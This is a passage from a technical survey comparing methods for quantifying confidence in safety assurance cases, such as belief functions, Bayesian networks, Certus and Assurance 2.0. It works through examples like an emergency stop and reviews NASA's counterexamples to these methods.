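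The eliminative interpretation makes sense if the search for doubts was thorough. If engineers looked hard for ways the interlock could fail and excluded each one, they have learned something about the interlock. Barrett and colleagues give an example in which confidence in a claim about an AI model rises from 0.6 to 0.85 when the developers refute one defeater, which raises confidence in the parent claim by 0.08. The 0.85 is hypothetical, and in practice an expert would have to supply it.

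Goodenough and colleagues avoid such estimates by reporting how many of the identified doubts have been resolved, for example 15 out of 29. They call this pair of numbers a Baconian probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) observes that the method does not define how much each resolved doubt should increase confidence.

Counting doubts also lets trivial ones improve the result. If the writer of the case adds ten trivial doubts and answers them all, the count rises to 25 out of 39, although nobody has learned anything new. A tool that converted these counts into subjective-logic opinions, with open doubts as unfavourable observations, would raise belief from 0.48 to 0.61. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes recording each defeater's rationale, severity and underlying assumptions, and says this matters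 most when someone dismisses a defeater.

Certus, the language for annotating arguments with verbal ratings, has changed how it treats answered doubts. In the 2025 version, the FUSE macro gave supporting items positive scores and defeaters negative ones, and averaged them. If one item supported a claim with "very high" confidence (5) and a defeater had "zero" credibility (0), the average would be 2.5, which rounded down to "low". A completely refuted doubt would therefore have lowered confidence in the claim by three levels.

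Diemert's 2026 version uses a scale from −4 for "reject" to +4 for "certain", with 0 for "uncertain", and has a separate FUSE for each interpretation. With "very high" support (now 3) and a fully rejected defeater, the eliminative and deductive versions of FUSE both leave the claim at "very high". Users can still write their own rules. Diemert and Weber designed Certus to check those rules against the defeater rules before calculating anything.

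### A doubt that is only half believed

The methods differ most when a doubt is neither established nor refuted. Suppose a claim has support of 0.9 ("very high" in Certus) and a single unanswered defeater that the assessor half believes ("uncertain" in Certus).

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Constellations approach | The argument is acceptable with probability 0.45 |
| Epistemic approach, coherent | Belief in the argument is at most 0.5 |
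| Belief functions, undercutting (discounting) | 0.45 for, 0 against, 0.55 uncommitted |
| Belief functions, rebutting (Dempster's rule) | 0.82 for, 0.09 against, 0.09 uncommitted |
| Subjective logic, refuting challenger | 0.45 for, 0.45 against, 0.10 uncommitted |
| Diemert's Bayesian network, full weight | 0.45 |
| Certus, eliminative FUSE | "Low" |
| Certus, deductive FUSE | "Very high" |
| Certus, strict FUSE | "Reject" |
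| Baconian probability | 0 of 1 doubts resolved |

Four of the methods give 0.45, but they assign the other 0.55 differently. Discounting assigns it to ignorance, while the refuting challenger assigns most of it to disbelief. In Diemert's network, 0.45 is below the point of uncertainty, so the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. That is too pessimistic when the reason against the claim is a faulty oracle. If the system would have an even chance of being safe without any test results, the probability that it is safe is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725.

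Strangely, Dempster's rule lowers belief in the claim less for evidence that directly contradicts it than for an equally credible doubt about the tests. The contradicting evidence leaves belief at 0.82, while the doubt cuts it to 0.45. This happens because the rule discards the contradictory mass of 0.45 and rescales the rest. For the same contradicting evidence, Yager's rule would give 0.45 for the claim, 0.05 against it and 0.50 uncommitted.

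The three Certus results cover almost the whole scale. Deductive FUSE ignores any defeater that is no more credible than "uncertain". Diemert acknowledges that such a defeater could still be right, but found no obvious place to set a lower threshold. He suggests the strict version for users who want more caution, although it rejects a claim over any remaining doubt, however slight. Neither version seems satisfactory for a half-believed defeater of an important claim, and an assessor would do better to write a specific rule.

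### Resolving doubts before calculating

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to defeat every defeater, or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk, before they calculate confidence. A half-believed doubt about the oracle would normally be too serious to accept, so instead of including it in the calculation, assessors would stop work until someone had investigated it.

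The investigation turns the doubt into a positive claim that needs evidence. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby asks how the testers evaluated their results and concludes that the case needs evidence for the quality of the oracle. In their example, Bloomfield and Rushby first assume, with 92% confidence, that the oracle is correct. They then replace this assumption with an argument based on reviews of the oracle and on how easy the specification is to test, which raises that confidence to 98% and confidence in the top claim from 96% to 98%.

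These results are averages of three subclaims, so they would be misleading if an assessor skipped the investigation. If the oracle were at 50%, the average would still be 82%, even though the test results mean little without a sound oracle.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this procedure with that of Cyra and Górski, which allows counterevidence to remain in the finished case. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods combine checking the logic, examining the doubts and measuring the argument's strength in one step. Separating these tasks helps in practice because a serious doubt then leads to an investigation instead of a slightly lower score for the argument's strength.

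However, the assessor has to make a yes-or-no decision about doubts that come in degrees. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that small doubts can add up, so ten minor warnings from a code-analysis tool might be acceptable but a hundred would not. They let the assessor either leave accepted doubts out of the calculation or give each one a probability that it will have no effect. The second option is safer when there are many accepted doubts, because the calculation can then include their combined effect.

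## Why do the approaches give different answers from the same evidence?

Methods that disagree about a half-believed doubt also disagree, but by less, when the evidence is mostly favourable. In the emergency-stop example, the test campaign report has masses of 0.8 for the claim, 0 against it and 0.2 uncommitted, and the design review report has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows the results of combining the two reports. The last column counts half of the uncommitted belief towards the claim, which puts every method on the same scale.

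| Method | For | Against | Uncommitted | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive rule | 0.480 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.740 |
| Weighted average | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.825 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.720 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.840 |
| Cautious rule | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.844 |
| ER algorithm | 0.767 | 0.041 | 0.192 | 0.863 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.818 | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.886 |
| Yager's rule | 0.840 | 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.910 |
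| Dempster's rule | 0.913 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.946 |
| Fréchet lower bound | – | – | – | 0.900 |
| Bayes' theorem, even prior | – | – | – | 0.964 |
| Independent doubts | – | – | – | 0.975 |

The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one report is reliable, which is too pessimistic here. If we exclude that rule, the figures for the claim range from about 0.7 for the two averaging methods to 0.975 for independent doubts. Part of this range comes from comparing beliefs with probabilities. On the common scale, the figures range from 0.825 to 0.975, but the largest doubt (0.175) is still seven times the smallest (0.025).

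### What the gaps depend on

On the common scale, the tests alone score 0.9 and the review alone scores 0.75. The averaging methods give a result between the two, so adding the review lowers confidence in the stop. Under Dempster's rule, Bayes' theorem and independent doubts, the review raises confidence because it is still favourable, though weaker than the tests. Averaging suits separate qualities, but when two reports address the same claim, the assessor needs a reason to average them, such as a suspicion that the review only repeats what the tests found.

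Within each family of methods, one gap comes from whether the methods treat the evidence as independent. Dempster's rule gives the claim 0.913, while the cautious rule, which allows for overlap, gives 0.75. Cumulative fusion gives 0.818 and averaging fusion 0.72. Among the probabilistic methods, independent doubts give 0.975 and the Fréchet bound gives 0.9. These disagreements are about facts rather than theories of belief, and someone can check the facts, such as whether the testers and the reviewers worked from the same drawing.

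Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion both assume independent evidence, but they give different answers because Dempster's rule treats the tests as possibly conclusive and cumulative fusion treats them as a small sample. Dempster's rule is therefore a better fit for a mathematical proof, which is either sound or worthless, and cumulative fusion is a better fit for repeated presses of a stop button.

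The treatment of uncommitted belief matters too, since the 0.975 falls to 0.92 if only the belief in favour counts.

### Where the methods agree

Suppose the reports leave no belief uncommitted and give the claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75. Dempster's rule multiplies the two figures for the claim to get 0.675 and the two against it to get 0.025. It discards the remaining 0.3, where the reports contradict each other, and rescales to get 0.675 / 0.7 = 0.964. Bayes' theorem gives the same result with an even prior.

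Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows how to turn any mass function into likelihoods by giving each possibility the total mass of all the sets that contain it. For the tests, "works" gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and "does not work" gets 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 5. The review's ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. Together they multiply the odds of "works" by 11.25, which raises its probability from an even prior of 0.5 to 0.918. Dempster's rule gives the same answer if the assessor enters the even prior as a third mass function.

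The same masses have now produced 0.918, 0.946 and 0.964, and the only difference is how the assessor dealt with ignorance:

- Splitting the uncommitted belief before combining the reports gives 0.964.
- Splitting it after combining them gives 0.946.
- Combining the masses with an even prior gives 0.918.

Splitting uncommitted belief equally between a claim and its negation gives the claim a higher probability than starting from an even prior. Suppose tests prove the claim with probability 0.8 and otherwise prove nothing. Splitting the remaining 0.2 equally raises the claim's probability to 0.9. To reach 0.9 from an even prior, the tests would need a likelihood ratio of 9, but their ratio is only 5.

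Dempster's rule and the formula for independent doubts also agree when no evidence counts against the claim. If the reviewers' 0.1 against the stop were uncommitted instead, both would give a belief in favour of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92.

The remaining difference comes from the prior. An assessor who starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches 0.556 after multiplying the odds by 11.25, and one who starts at 0.9 reaches 0.990. Dempster's rule without a prior gives both assessors 0.913. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) explains that a belief function does not condition on the parts of the evidence that have no specified probabilities.

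Suppose the tests are conclusive with probability 0.8, and otherwise so poor that any stop would pass. If only one stop in ten works, the chance of a pass is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. After a pass, the probability that the stop works is 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36. The probability that the tests were conclusive falls from 0.8 to 0.29, because when a stop is probably faulty, a pass is a reason to suspect the tests. Belief functions leave out the prior, so the belief that the stop works stays at 0.8. This is lower than the Bayesian probability only for priors above about 0.44, so belief functions are not automatically the cautious choice. For a design with a poor record, leaving out the prior could be a serious mistake.

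### The betting argument

The classic argument for probability, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed between the world wars, is about bets. Suppose an assessor treats belief as a fair price and sells two tickets. One costs $0.913 and pays $1 if the emergency stop works, and the other costs $0.022 and pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who buys both pays $0.935 and is certain to collect $1, so the assessor is certain to lose 6.5 cents. Prices that obey the rules of probability prevent such a certain loss.

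A defender can reply that belief is the most the assessor would pay for a ticket, and plausibility is the least the assessor would sell it for. The assessor would then buy the "works" ticket for at most $0.913 and sell it for at least $0.978, and nobody can exploit those prices in this way. But the assessor won't trade at any price in between, while a regulator has to decide whether to approve the machine.

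In Smets's transferable belief model, people hold and combine their beliefs as masses, and convert them into probabilities only when they must act. To convert them, they divide each set's mass equally among its members. For a true-or-false claim, this is the equal split in the last column of the table.

The separation removes the certain loss on any one occasion, but it makes the betting probabilities depend on how someone lists the possibilities, which the masses avoided. In the failed system, an expert gave component A a mass of 0.3 and left 0.7 on all three components, so the betting probability of A is 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 0.53. If an engineer lists component C as two parts, that probability drops to 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475, although nobody has learned anything about A.

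### Pearl's cases

Pearl's objections go beyond bets at a single moment. In a well-known puzzle, a fair lottery has chosen one of three prisoners, A, B and C, for a pardon, and the other two will die. A asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully names B. A's chance of survival was one third before the answer, and it stays at one third if the jailer chooses at random whenever both B and C will die. If nobody knows how the jailer chooses, A's chance could be anywhere from zero to one half.

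Dempster's rule gives A a belief in survival of exactly one half, with no belief left uncommitted, and it gives the same result if the jailer names C. A's belief therefore rises from a third to a half whatever the jailer says, so A could have raised it before hearing the answer. Pearl points out that such a reasoner would pay for useless information. The betting step doesn't help, because A's betting probability also rises from a third to a half. If A sold a $1 survival ticket at the first price and bought it back at the second, A would lose about 17 cents for certain.

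Belief functions can give odd answers even when the rescaling in Dempster's rule is not the cause, as another of Pearl's examples shows. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is one half, but his belief in winning is 0 because neither side of the coin guarantees a win. That belief would rise to one half once he learned which sandwich Mary had made. Pearl concludes that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, whereas a decision usually needs the probability that the claim is true. The betting step does help here, because it gives one half both before and after Paul learns about the sandwich.

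The case closest to safety arguments concerns if-then rules. Suppose an emergency stop works with certainty 0.9 in automatic mode and 0.7 in manual mode, and nobody knows which mode the operator will choose. Intuitively, the overall certainty should be between 0.7 and 0.9. Many belief-function programs of the time assigned a mass to each if-then statement and combined them, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If an engineer divides manual mode into three speeds, each with certainty 0.7, the belief falls to 0.31. Idmessaoud and colleagues' method for safety arguments also assigns masses to if-then statements, so it seems open to the same objection when an assessor knows that one of several premises is true but not which.

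Smets blames most of the errors in this literature on uncritical use of Dempster's two rules, one for combining evidence and one for conditioning on a fact, and cites Pearl's paper. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts that Pearl's argument holds under its own assumptions, but questions whether the numbers always need a meaning independent of the procedure that uses them. These replies answer part of the criticism, but the assessor still has to work out when the rules are safe to use.

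### Updating a belief and combining evidence

In *Two Views of Belief*, Halpern and Fagin (1990) argue that many of the paradoxes come from mixing two interpretations of a belief function. The first is a generalised probability, in which belief is the lowest value in a set of possible probabilities. The second is a measure of evidence, which takes an assessor from a prior to a new probability. In their view, updating makes sense for a generalised probability and Dempster's rule of combination for evidence.

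Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, a paper first issued in 1989, work out the updating side. When someone learns that *B* is true, the new belief in *A* is the lowest value that any probability in the set would give it:

Bel(*A* | *B*) = Bel(*A* and *B*) / [Bel(*A* and *B*) + Pl(not *A* and *B*)]

For the prisoner, this gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of one half, which is exactly the range that comes from not knowing how the jailer chooses. Fagin and Halpern also explain why Dempster's conditioning gives the puzzling answer of one half. That answer is right if the jailer names B whenever that answer is true, but nothing in the story supports this assumption. A drawback of their own rule is that the result can depend on the order in which two facts are learned.

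In a safety case, an assessor updates after learning that the machine will only run at low speed, and combines after receiving a second test report. On the evidence view, the emergency-stop masses are a reason to multiply the odds by 11.25, whatever the odds were before, rather than the assessor's final opinion of the stop. Pearl accepts a similar role for belief functions, using them to translate people's statements about evidence into likelihoods.

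Other critics reject Dempster's rule even for combining evidence. In *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Tchamova and Dezert (2012) construct an example in which one source decides the result at any level of conflict. With invented figures, suppose two experts investigate why a stop failed:

| Possible cause | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
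| Relay or button | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wiring | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Dezert, Wang and Tchamova (2012) discuss an example in which the second expert's opinion has no effect on the result. They conclude from it that the theory applies only to certain situations, which still need to be identified.

Bayes' theorem behaves the same way, so the example is less damaging than it looks. An assessor who gives the wiring a prior probability of zero can never raise it, and the second expert's evidence doesn't distinguish the relay from the button. As with Zadeh's doctors, the problem arises when a source rules something out completely. If the assessor discounts the first expert by 20%, the wiring gets a mass of 0.17.

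Tchamova and Dezert prefer a rule called PCR5, which divides each conflicting product among the possibilities that caused it, in proportion to their masses. For the emergency stop, it gives 0.911 for the claim, 0.029 against it and 0.060 uncommitted, almost the same as Dempster's rule. The choice between these rules matters far less here than whether the two reports are independent.

### Sets of probabilities

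A probabilist can record ignorance without belief functions by using a set of priors instead of one and updating each of them. If the priors for the emergency stop range from 0.1 to 0.9, the posterior probabilities range from 0.556 to 0.990.

Sets of probabilities can also express things that masses cannot. In one of Pearl's examples, three possible events each have a probability of at most one half. An expert might know only this about three components that could have caused a failure. To represent it with masses, each pair of components would need a mass of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

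In *Respecting evidence*, Smith (2022) agrees that sets of probabilities can represent every distinction that belief functions can, but prefers belief functions because they are simpler. For example, a belief function represents complete ignorance by putting a mass of 1 on the whole list of possibilities, whereas the other approach uses an infinite set containing every possible probability function.

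Smith also discusses two problems with updating sets of probabilities. The first is belief inertia. If the priors for the emergency stop range from 0 to 1, the results do too, however many tests the stop passes, because no evidence can move a prior of 0 or 1. The second is dilation, in which new information makes an opinion vaguer. The prisoner's chance starts at exactly one third, but after either answer from the jailer it could be anything from 0 to one half.

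Smith argues that belief functions avoid both inertia and dilation. For inertia this is a real advantage, since combining total ignorance with a test report gives the test report. The argument is weaker for dilation, because in the prisoner puzzle Dempster's rule avoids the vague answer only by assuming something about the jailer that nobody knows.

### Three questions in one calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby object that evidential reasoning assesses an argument's soundness, its responses to challenges and its strength all at once. They find the approach plausible for assessing evidence, but think it poorly represents the logical steps higher up in an argument.

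The reviewers' worry about the relay supports this criticism. Dempster's rule turns the worry into a mass of 0.022 against the claim, although an inspection would show whether the relay was faulty.

However, this objection applies more to how assessors work than to the mathematics. An assessor can check the logic and have the relay inspected before using Dempster's rule. If the inspection justifies moving the review's 0.1 to belief in the claim, the rule gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for diverse subclaims gives the same result if it uses only each report's belief in favour of the claim.

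Probability alone does not prevent strong subclaims from masking a weak one either. Suppose a claim rests on twenty equally weighted subclaims, nineteen with a confidence of 0.95 and one with 0.1. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for partitioned subclaims gives the claim a confidence of 0.91. They rely on an earlier logical check to reject such an argument, and the same check would protect a method based on belief functions.

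A single probability is at least as open as evidential reasoning to the charge of putting too much into one figure. A probability of 0.9 could come from the emergency-stop tests, with nothing against the claim and 0.2 uncommitted, or from a report with 0.1 against the claim and nothing uncommitted. The assessor should look for more evidence in the first case and for a fault in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby's procedure separates the two cases before the calculation starts, while the masses keep them separate in the result.

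### From an interval to a decision

Strat (1990) notes in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that belief function theory has no formal procedure for making decisions, and that when information is missing, no theory can be used to recommend an action without further assumptions.

Suppose a regulator requires a confidence of 0.95 in the emergency stop. Dempster's rule gives an interval from 0.913 (belief) to 0.978 (plausibility), so the stop fails if judged by belief and passes if judged by plausibility. Splitting the uncommitted belief equally after combining the reports gives 0.946, which narrowly fails, but splitting it before combining them gives 0.964, which passes.

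One way to make the assumption explicit is to choose a weight ρ between 0 and 1 for the favourable end of the interval:

probability for the decision = Bel + ρ × (Pl − Bel)

With ρ = 0 the regulator uses belief alone, and ρ = 0.5 gives the equal split. The stop reaches 0.95 only if ρ is at least 0.57, so anyone who wants to approve it would have to explain why more than half of the ignorance should count in its favour.

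Sometimes the choice of ρ doesn't matter. Suppose the loss is 1 unit from a delay and *L* units from putting a faulty stop into service. Using the stop now is better if the probability of a fault, multiplied by *L*, is less than 1. That probability lies between 0.022 and 0.087, so the regulator should approve the stop if *L* is below 11.5 and delay it if *L* is above 46, whatever the value of ρ. The decision depends on how the regulator treats ignorance only if *L* is between these figures.

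In that middle range, it may be better to reduce the ignorance than to argue about ρ. The reviewers left 0.3 uncommitted because they never received some of the drawings. If the missing drawings fully supported the claim, Dempster's rule would give the claim a belief of 0.978. If they counted fully against it, the result would be 0.882. That is below the present belief of 0.913, so a regulator who approves the stop on belief alone could still see that belief fall when the drawings arrive.

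## Do the calculated numbers deserve trust?

A regulator who approves a machine because its calculated confidence exceeds 0.95 assumes that the figure reflects how well the evidence supports the claim. The mathematics cannot guarantee this. Dempster's rule and Bayes' theorem both follow from their assumptions, but an assessor can apply either to a bad argument or to poor judgments. Experiments and case histories could show whether the results are trustworthy in practice, but there are few of either.

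### The NASA study

Graydon and Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center published their report on the question in 2016 and a journal version in 2017. They tried to find every proposal for calculating confidence in an assurance argument, using web searches, research databases, reference lists and alerts for new papers. They ended up with 12 methods from 15 papers.

For each method, they noted its inventors' claims and evidence, repeated the published example, and looked for a variation that would make the result absurd. They kept to the original formulas, weights and style of argument as far as they could, so that nobody could blame an absurd result on misuse. One such counterexample shows that a method's output can't be trusted in every case, though not that the method is usually wrong. The inventors therefore need better evidence than a worked example with a plausible answer.

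Graydon and Holloway had difficulty even reproducing the examples. Cyra and Górski had not published their scaling functions, so reproducing their work required access to their software. Nair and colleagues declined to share their tool. Another paper had errors in its equations, so Graydon and Holloway had to work out the intended rule from the results. They eventually reproduced 10 of the 12 examples, at least in part.

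They found counterexamples for nine methods. They could not properly test the other three, because two had no worked example that anyone could repeat and the third used a Bayesian network whose claims were too unclear to vary sensibly.

### One ruined proof among 21 hazards

The first counterexample uses the belief-function method of Ayoub and colleagues, which averages the masses for separate hazards. A system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a formal proof supports the claim that the developers have eliminated the hazard, with masses of 0.8 for the claim, 0.1 against it and 0.1 uncommitted. For the last hazard, a fault tree analysis and tests support the claim with a mass of 0.815. Averaging over all 21 hazards gives the top claim a support of 0.801.

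Suppose someone typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it should. Graydon and Holloway change its masses to 0.05 for, 0.9 against and 0.05 uncommitted. Support for the top claim falls only to 0.765, because 20 good results outweigh one bad one. In another variation, all the proofs are sound, but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety case allows. Support is then 0.777.

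Ayoub and colleagues gave no exact rule for accepting an argument, but they rejected one because its uncommitted belief was very high compared with its support. Both of these arguments pass by that standard. An engineer relying on the result could decide there was nothing to investigate.

The next variation keeps the ruined proof but combines hazards 1 to 19 into one broad hazard, with the same dangerous states, safeguards and evidence. Graydon and Holloway report that support drops from 0.765 to 0.079, and conclude that an arbitrary choice about how to divide the hazards can determine whether the system is acceptable.

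However, the published figure of 0.079 appears to be an arithmetic error. Only three hazards remain after the merger, and their support adds up to 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815 = 1.665. Dividing this by 3 gives 0.555, whereas dividing it by the original 21 gives 0.079.

| Argument | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, sound evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, one ruined proof | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
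| 19 hazards merged, one ruined proof (published) | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
| 19 hazards merged, one ruined proof (corrected) | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

The correction changes the verdict, since an argument with 0.555 in support and only 0.075 uncommitted would still pass. But a change in wording still lowers support by 0.21, and the method now accepts a system even when the evidence is against one of its three hazards being under control. Graydon and Holloway found the same effect, with no error to correct, in a method by Yamamoto that rates claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"). Merging nine of ten hazards lowered the top claim's rating from 1.85 to 1.25.

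Equal weights cause most of this sensitivity. If the merged hazard had 19 times the weight of each of the others, support would stay at 0.765. But the published papers that use weights for hazards give them all the same weight in their examples and don't explain how to choose different weights. Better weights still wouldn't reveal the ruined proof.

### A hazard list that nobody trusts

The second counterexample concerns a Bayesian network that Zhao and three colleagues published in 2012. It evaluates the claim that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The assessor is 90% confident that they have eliminated these hazards and, originally, 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. The calculated confidence in safety is 89.5%.

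Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the hazard list. When they raised it to 99.9%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe was 90.0%. When they cut it to 0.1%, which means that the assessor is almost certain that hazards are missing, the result was 86.4%. An assessor who distrusted the hazard analysis that much would not be 86% confident that the system was safe.

One of the network's probability tables explains the result. An incomplete list matters only if information about the missing hazards is obtainable, and even then the table gives an 80% chance that the premises are adequate. If *h* is the confidence that the list is complete and *q* is the probability that the missing information is obtainable, then

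confidence in safety = 0.9 × [1 − 0.2 × *q* × (1 − *h*)].

The result cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, however bad the list is. Zhao and colleagues themselves called the table "very arbitrary" and said experts should discuss it in practice.

The NASA report lists *q* as 85%, but its results are only correct if *q* is 20%. With 85%, confidence in safety would be 87.7% for the original hazard list and 74.7% for the distrusted one. This drop of 13 percentage points, instead of 3, is less absurd but still far too small.

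### Hidden doubts and magnified doubts

Six of the 12 methods let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence. In an example about engine software, a method based on Dempster's rule put 97% of belief in "very high" confidence, even though confidence was very low that the software met one of its four safety requirements. In another example, an aircraft's airspeed sensor failed more often than its safety limit allowed, but a Bayesian network that averaged its inputs lowered confidence in the safety claim only from "high" to "medium".

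A network from a European project called SERENE treats the frequency and severity of failures separately. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, but paired them differently. The most frequent failure is trivial in the good system and the most severe in the bad one. If risk is the sum of each frequency times its severity, the bad system is about a million times as risky, but the network gives both systems the same safety score.

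Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite fault, because it multiplies beliefs when every premise must be true. Graydon and Holloway tested it on a system with 20 hazards, with certainty or "very high confidence" that 17 were under control and "high confidence" for the other three. The result was "very low confidence" in the system's safety. Slightly weaker evidence lowered the result to "lack of confidence", the same as for a system with strong evidence that one hazard was not under control. A regulator who set a threshold to reject the system with the known problem would therefore also reject the one with ordinary doubts about many hazards.

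This last counterexample is less convincing than the others. If 20 independent claims must all be true and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all are true is only 0.36. People may find this implausible because they underestimate how much small doubts add up. Graydon and Holloway had no record of which systems turned out to be safe, so they relied on their own judgment of what was plausible. That judgment is hard to dispute for the ruined proof or the distrusted hazard list, but easier to dispute for a long list of moderate doubts.

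### Does checking the logic first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to these counterexamples in their work on Assurance 2.0. They agree that most of the results are implausible, but blame this on calculating confidence for arguments that are not logically sound. Their procedure starts with a logical check, which the claim with the ruined proof would fail, so work would stop until someone dealt with the problem. They admit that without this check, their own averaging formula would hide the problem too.

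For the distrusted hazard list, they treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it. Confidence in safety is then 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% for the original list and 0.9 × 0.999 = 89.9% for the optimistic one. If confidence in completeness were 0.1%, the formula would give 0.09%, although they would reject the argument before calculating anything.

The formula does respond to the hazard list, but 0.09% is best read as the confidence that this argument justifies, because a system with an incomplete hazard list may still be safe. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mention another formula that gives the claim a probability of one half whenever the sideclaim is false. It would put confidence in safety at about 50% here. They advise against using it because the figure would suggest more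 precision than the assessor's knowledge supports.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the merged hazards contrived. They say an argument usually divides into parts for a good reason, and confidence in the parts changes when the division does. If a developer splits one test campaign into ten, each small campaign justifies less confidence than the whole, so the average doesn't change wildly. This is reasonable for test campaigns but not for hazards, because it is easier to be confident that one hazard has been eliminated than that 19 have. Their formula for partitioned subclaims is a better answer, because its weights represent shares of the risk, so a merged hazard would have the combined weight of its parts.

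The soundness check prevents the worst results, but it relies on people to make the decision that the number was supposed to support. Somebody has to notice the ruined proof and judge that the claim is no longer acceptable, which is easy when the support is 0.05 and harder when it is 0.6. Suppose assessors accept 20 equally weighted subclaims as true, with confidence of 0.95 in 19 of them and 0.6 in the last. The average is 0.93, compared with 0.95 if all were equally strong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilistic assessment helps to identify such weak subclaims, but it can do so only if the assessor looks at the separate figures, because the average hardly changes. They also recommend the older product and sum-of-doubts rules as extra warning signs, because a weak subclaim changes their results sharply.

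The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Graydon and Holloway object to using a calculated figure as the basis for putting a system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby use the figure only after people have judged the argument sound, to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. This answers the objection insofar as the figure no longer decides whether the system goes into service. The reliability of the whole procedure then depends on how well people judge soundness, which the replies address with reasoning and examples rather than measurements.

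### Would words be safer?

Some defenders of calculation argue that assessors have to judge confidence somehow, so an imperfect number is better than none. But a systematic method doesn't help if it consistently gives the wrong answer, and Graydon and Holloway reply that a number of unknown quality may be worse than a verbal judgment of equally unknown quality, because readers tend to trust the number more.

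Verbal judgments have also caused failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, where decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. For a failure involving numbers, they cite the Challenger disaster, where engineers were worried about how the space shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

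Hafver and colleagues try to avoid both problems. They point out that a reader can't tell from a number how someone arrived at it, and so still has to judge the knowledge behind it. In their method, a claim is "true" or "false" only if that knowledge is strong, and otherwise "uncertain". Knowledge is strong if the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. An assessor may also assume that a claim is true if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond.

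A claim that needs several subclaims cannot be counted as true if any of them is uncertain. A claim is also uncertain if its sideclaim is uncertain or false. Hafver and colleagues apply these rules to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool finds as many cracks in test images as experts do, but experts might find more by inspecting the real structure. Because this doubt is unresolved, the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection remains uncertain.

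With the proof for hazard 20 ruined, the system would not count as safe under this method, no matter how many of the 21 hazards had sound proofs or how the analysts grouped them. However, the method can't distinguish a slight doubt from a serious one. Hafver and colleagues think this is right, because an argument with any remaining uncertainty needs more work. The method may be too strict for systems with modest risks, and people could disagree about whether knowledge is "strong" just as they could about 0.8. It has not been tested on real cases.

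### Tests with people

Only two of the 12 methods in the NASA study had any empirical evaluation. Cyra and Górski ran an experiment with 31 final-year master's students in information technology, who first attended a two-hour lecture on the subject. The students were divided into three groups, each with a different type of argument, and each student received five simple arguments. They were told how good the premises (or, in one group, the separate supporting arguments) were and rated the conclusion. They later rated some of the same conclusions again.

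A student's rating typically differed from the method's result by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on the verbal scales, depending on the type of argument and the scale. A student's first and second ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps. (Both ranges are root-mean-square values, which give large differences extra weight.) The method's results therefore matched the students' ratings about as closely as the students' first and second ratings matched each other.

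This is a respectable result for a method meant to imitate human judgment, but there are several reasons not to read much into it:

- Cyra and Górski used the same ratings to set the method's scaling functions and to measure its accuracy. The usual safeguard is to fit the functions to some participants and test them on the others, and their papers do not mention doing this.
- Experienced safety assessors might rate arguments differently from students.
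- Five short arguments of each type may not represent the arguments in real safety cases.
- The students could all have been wrong. The experiment measures agreement with people, and there was no independently correct answer.

The last limitation matters particularly because Cyra and Górski justify their method partly on the grounds that people reason badly about complex inferences from uncertain sources. A method fitted to people's judgments can't correct errors in those judgments. It could still be useful if people judge single steps well but combine many of them badly, but the experiment tested only single steps. The errors of 0.66 steps on the four-level decision scale and 1.10 steps on the six-level confidence scale each equal 0.22 on the underlying scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough to matter in a long argument.

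Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts, whom they chose personally or recruited through LinkedIn. After watching a presentation, the experts said whether they agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral.

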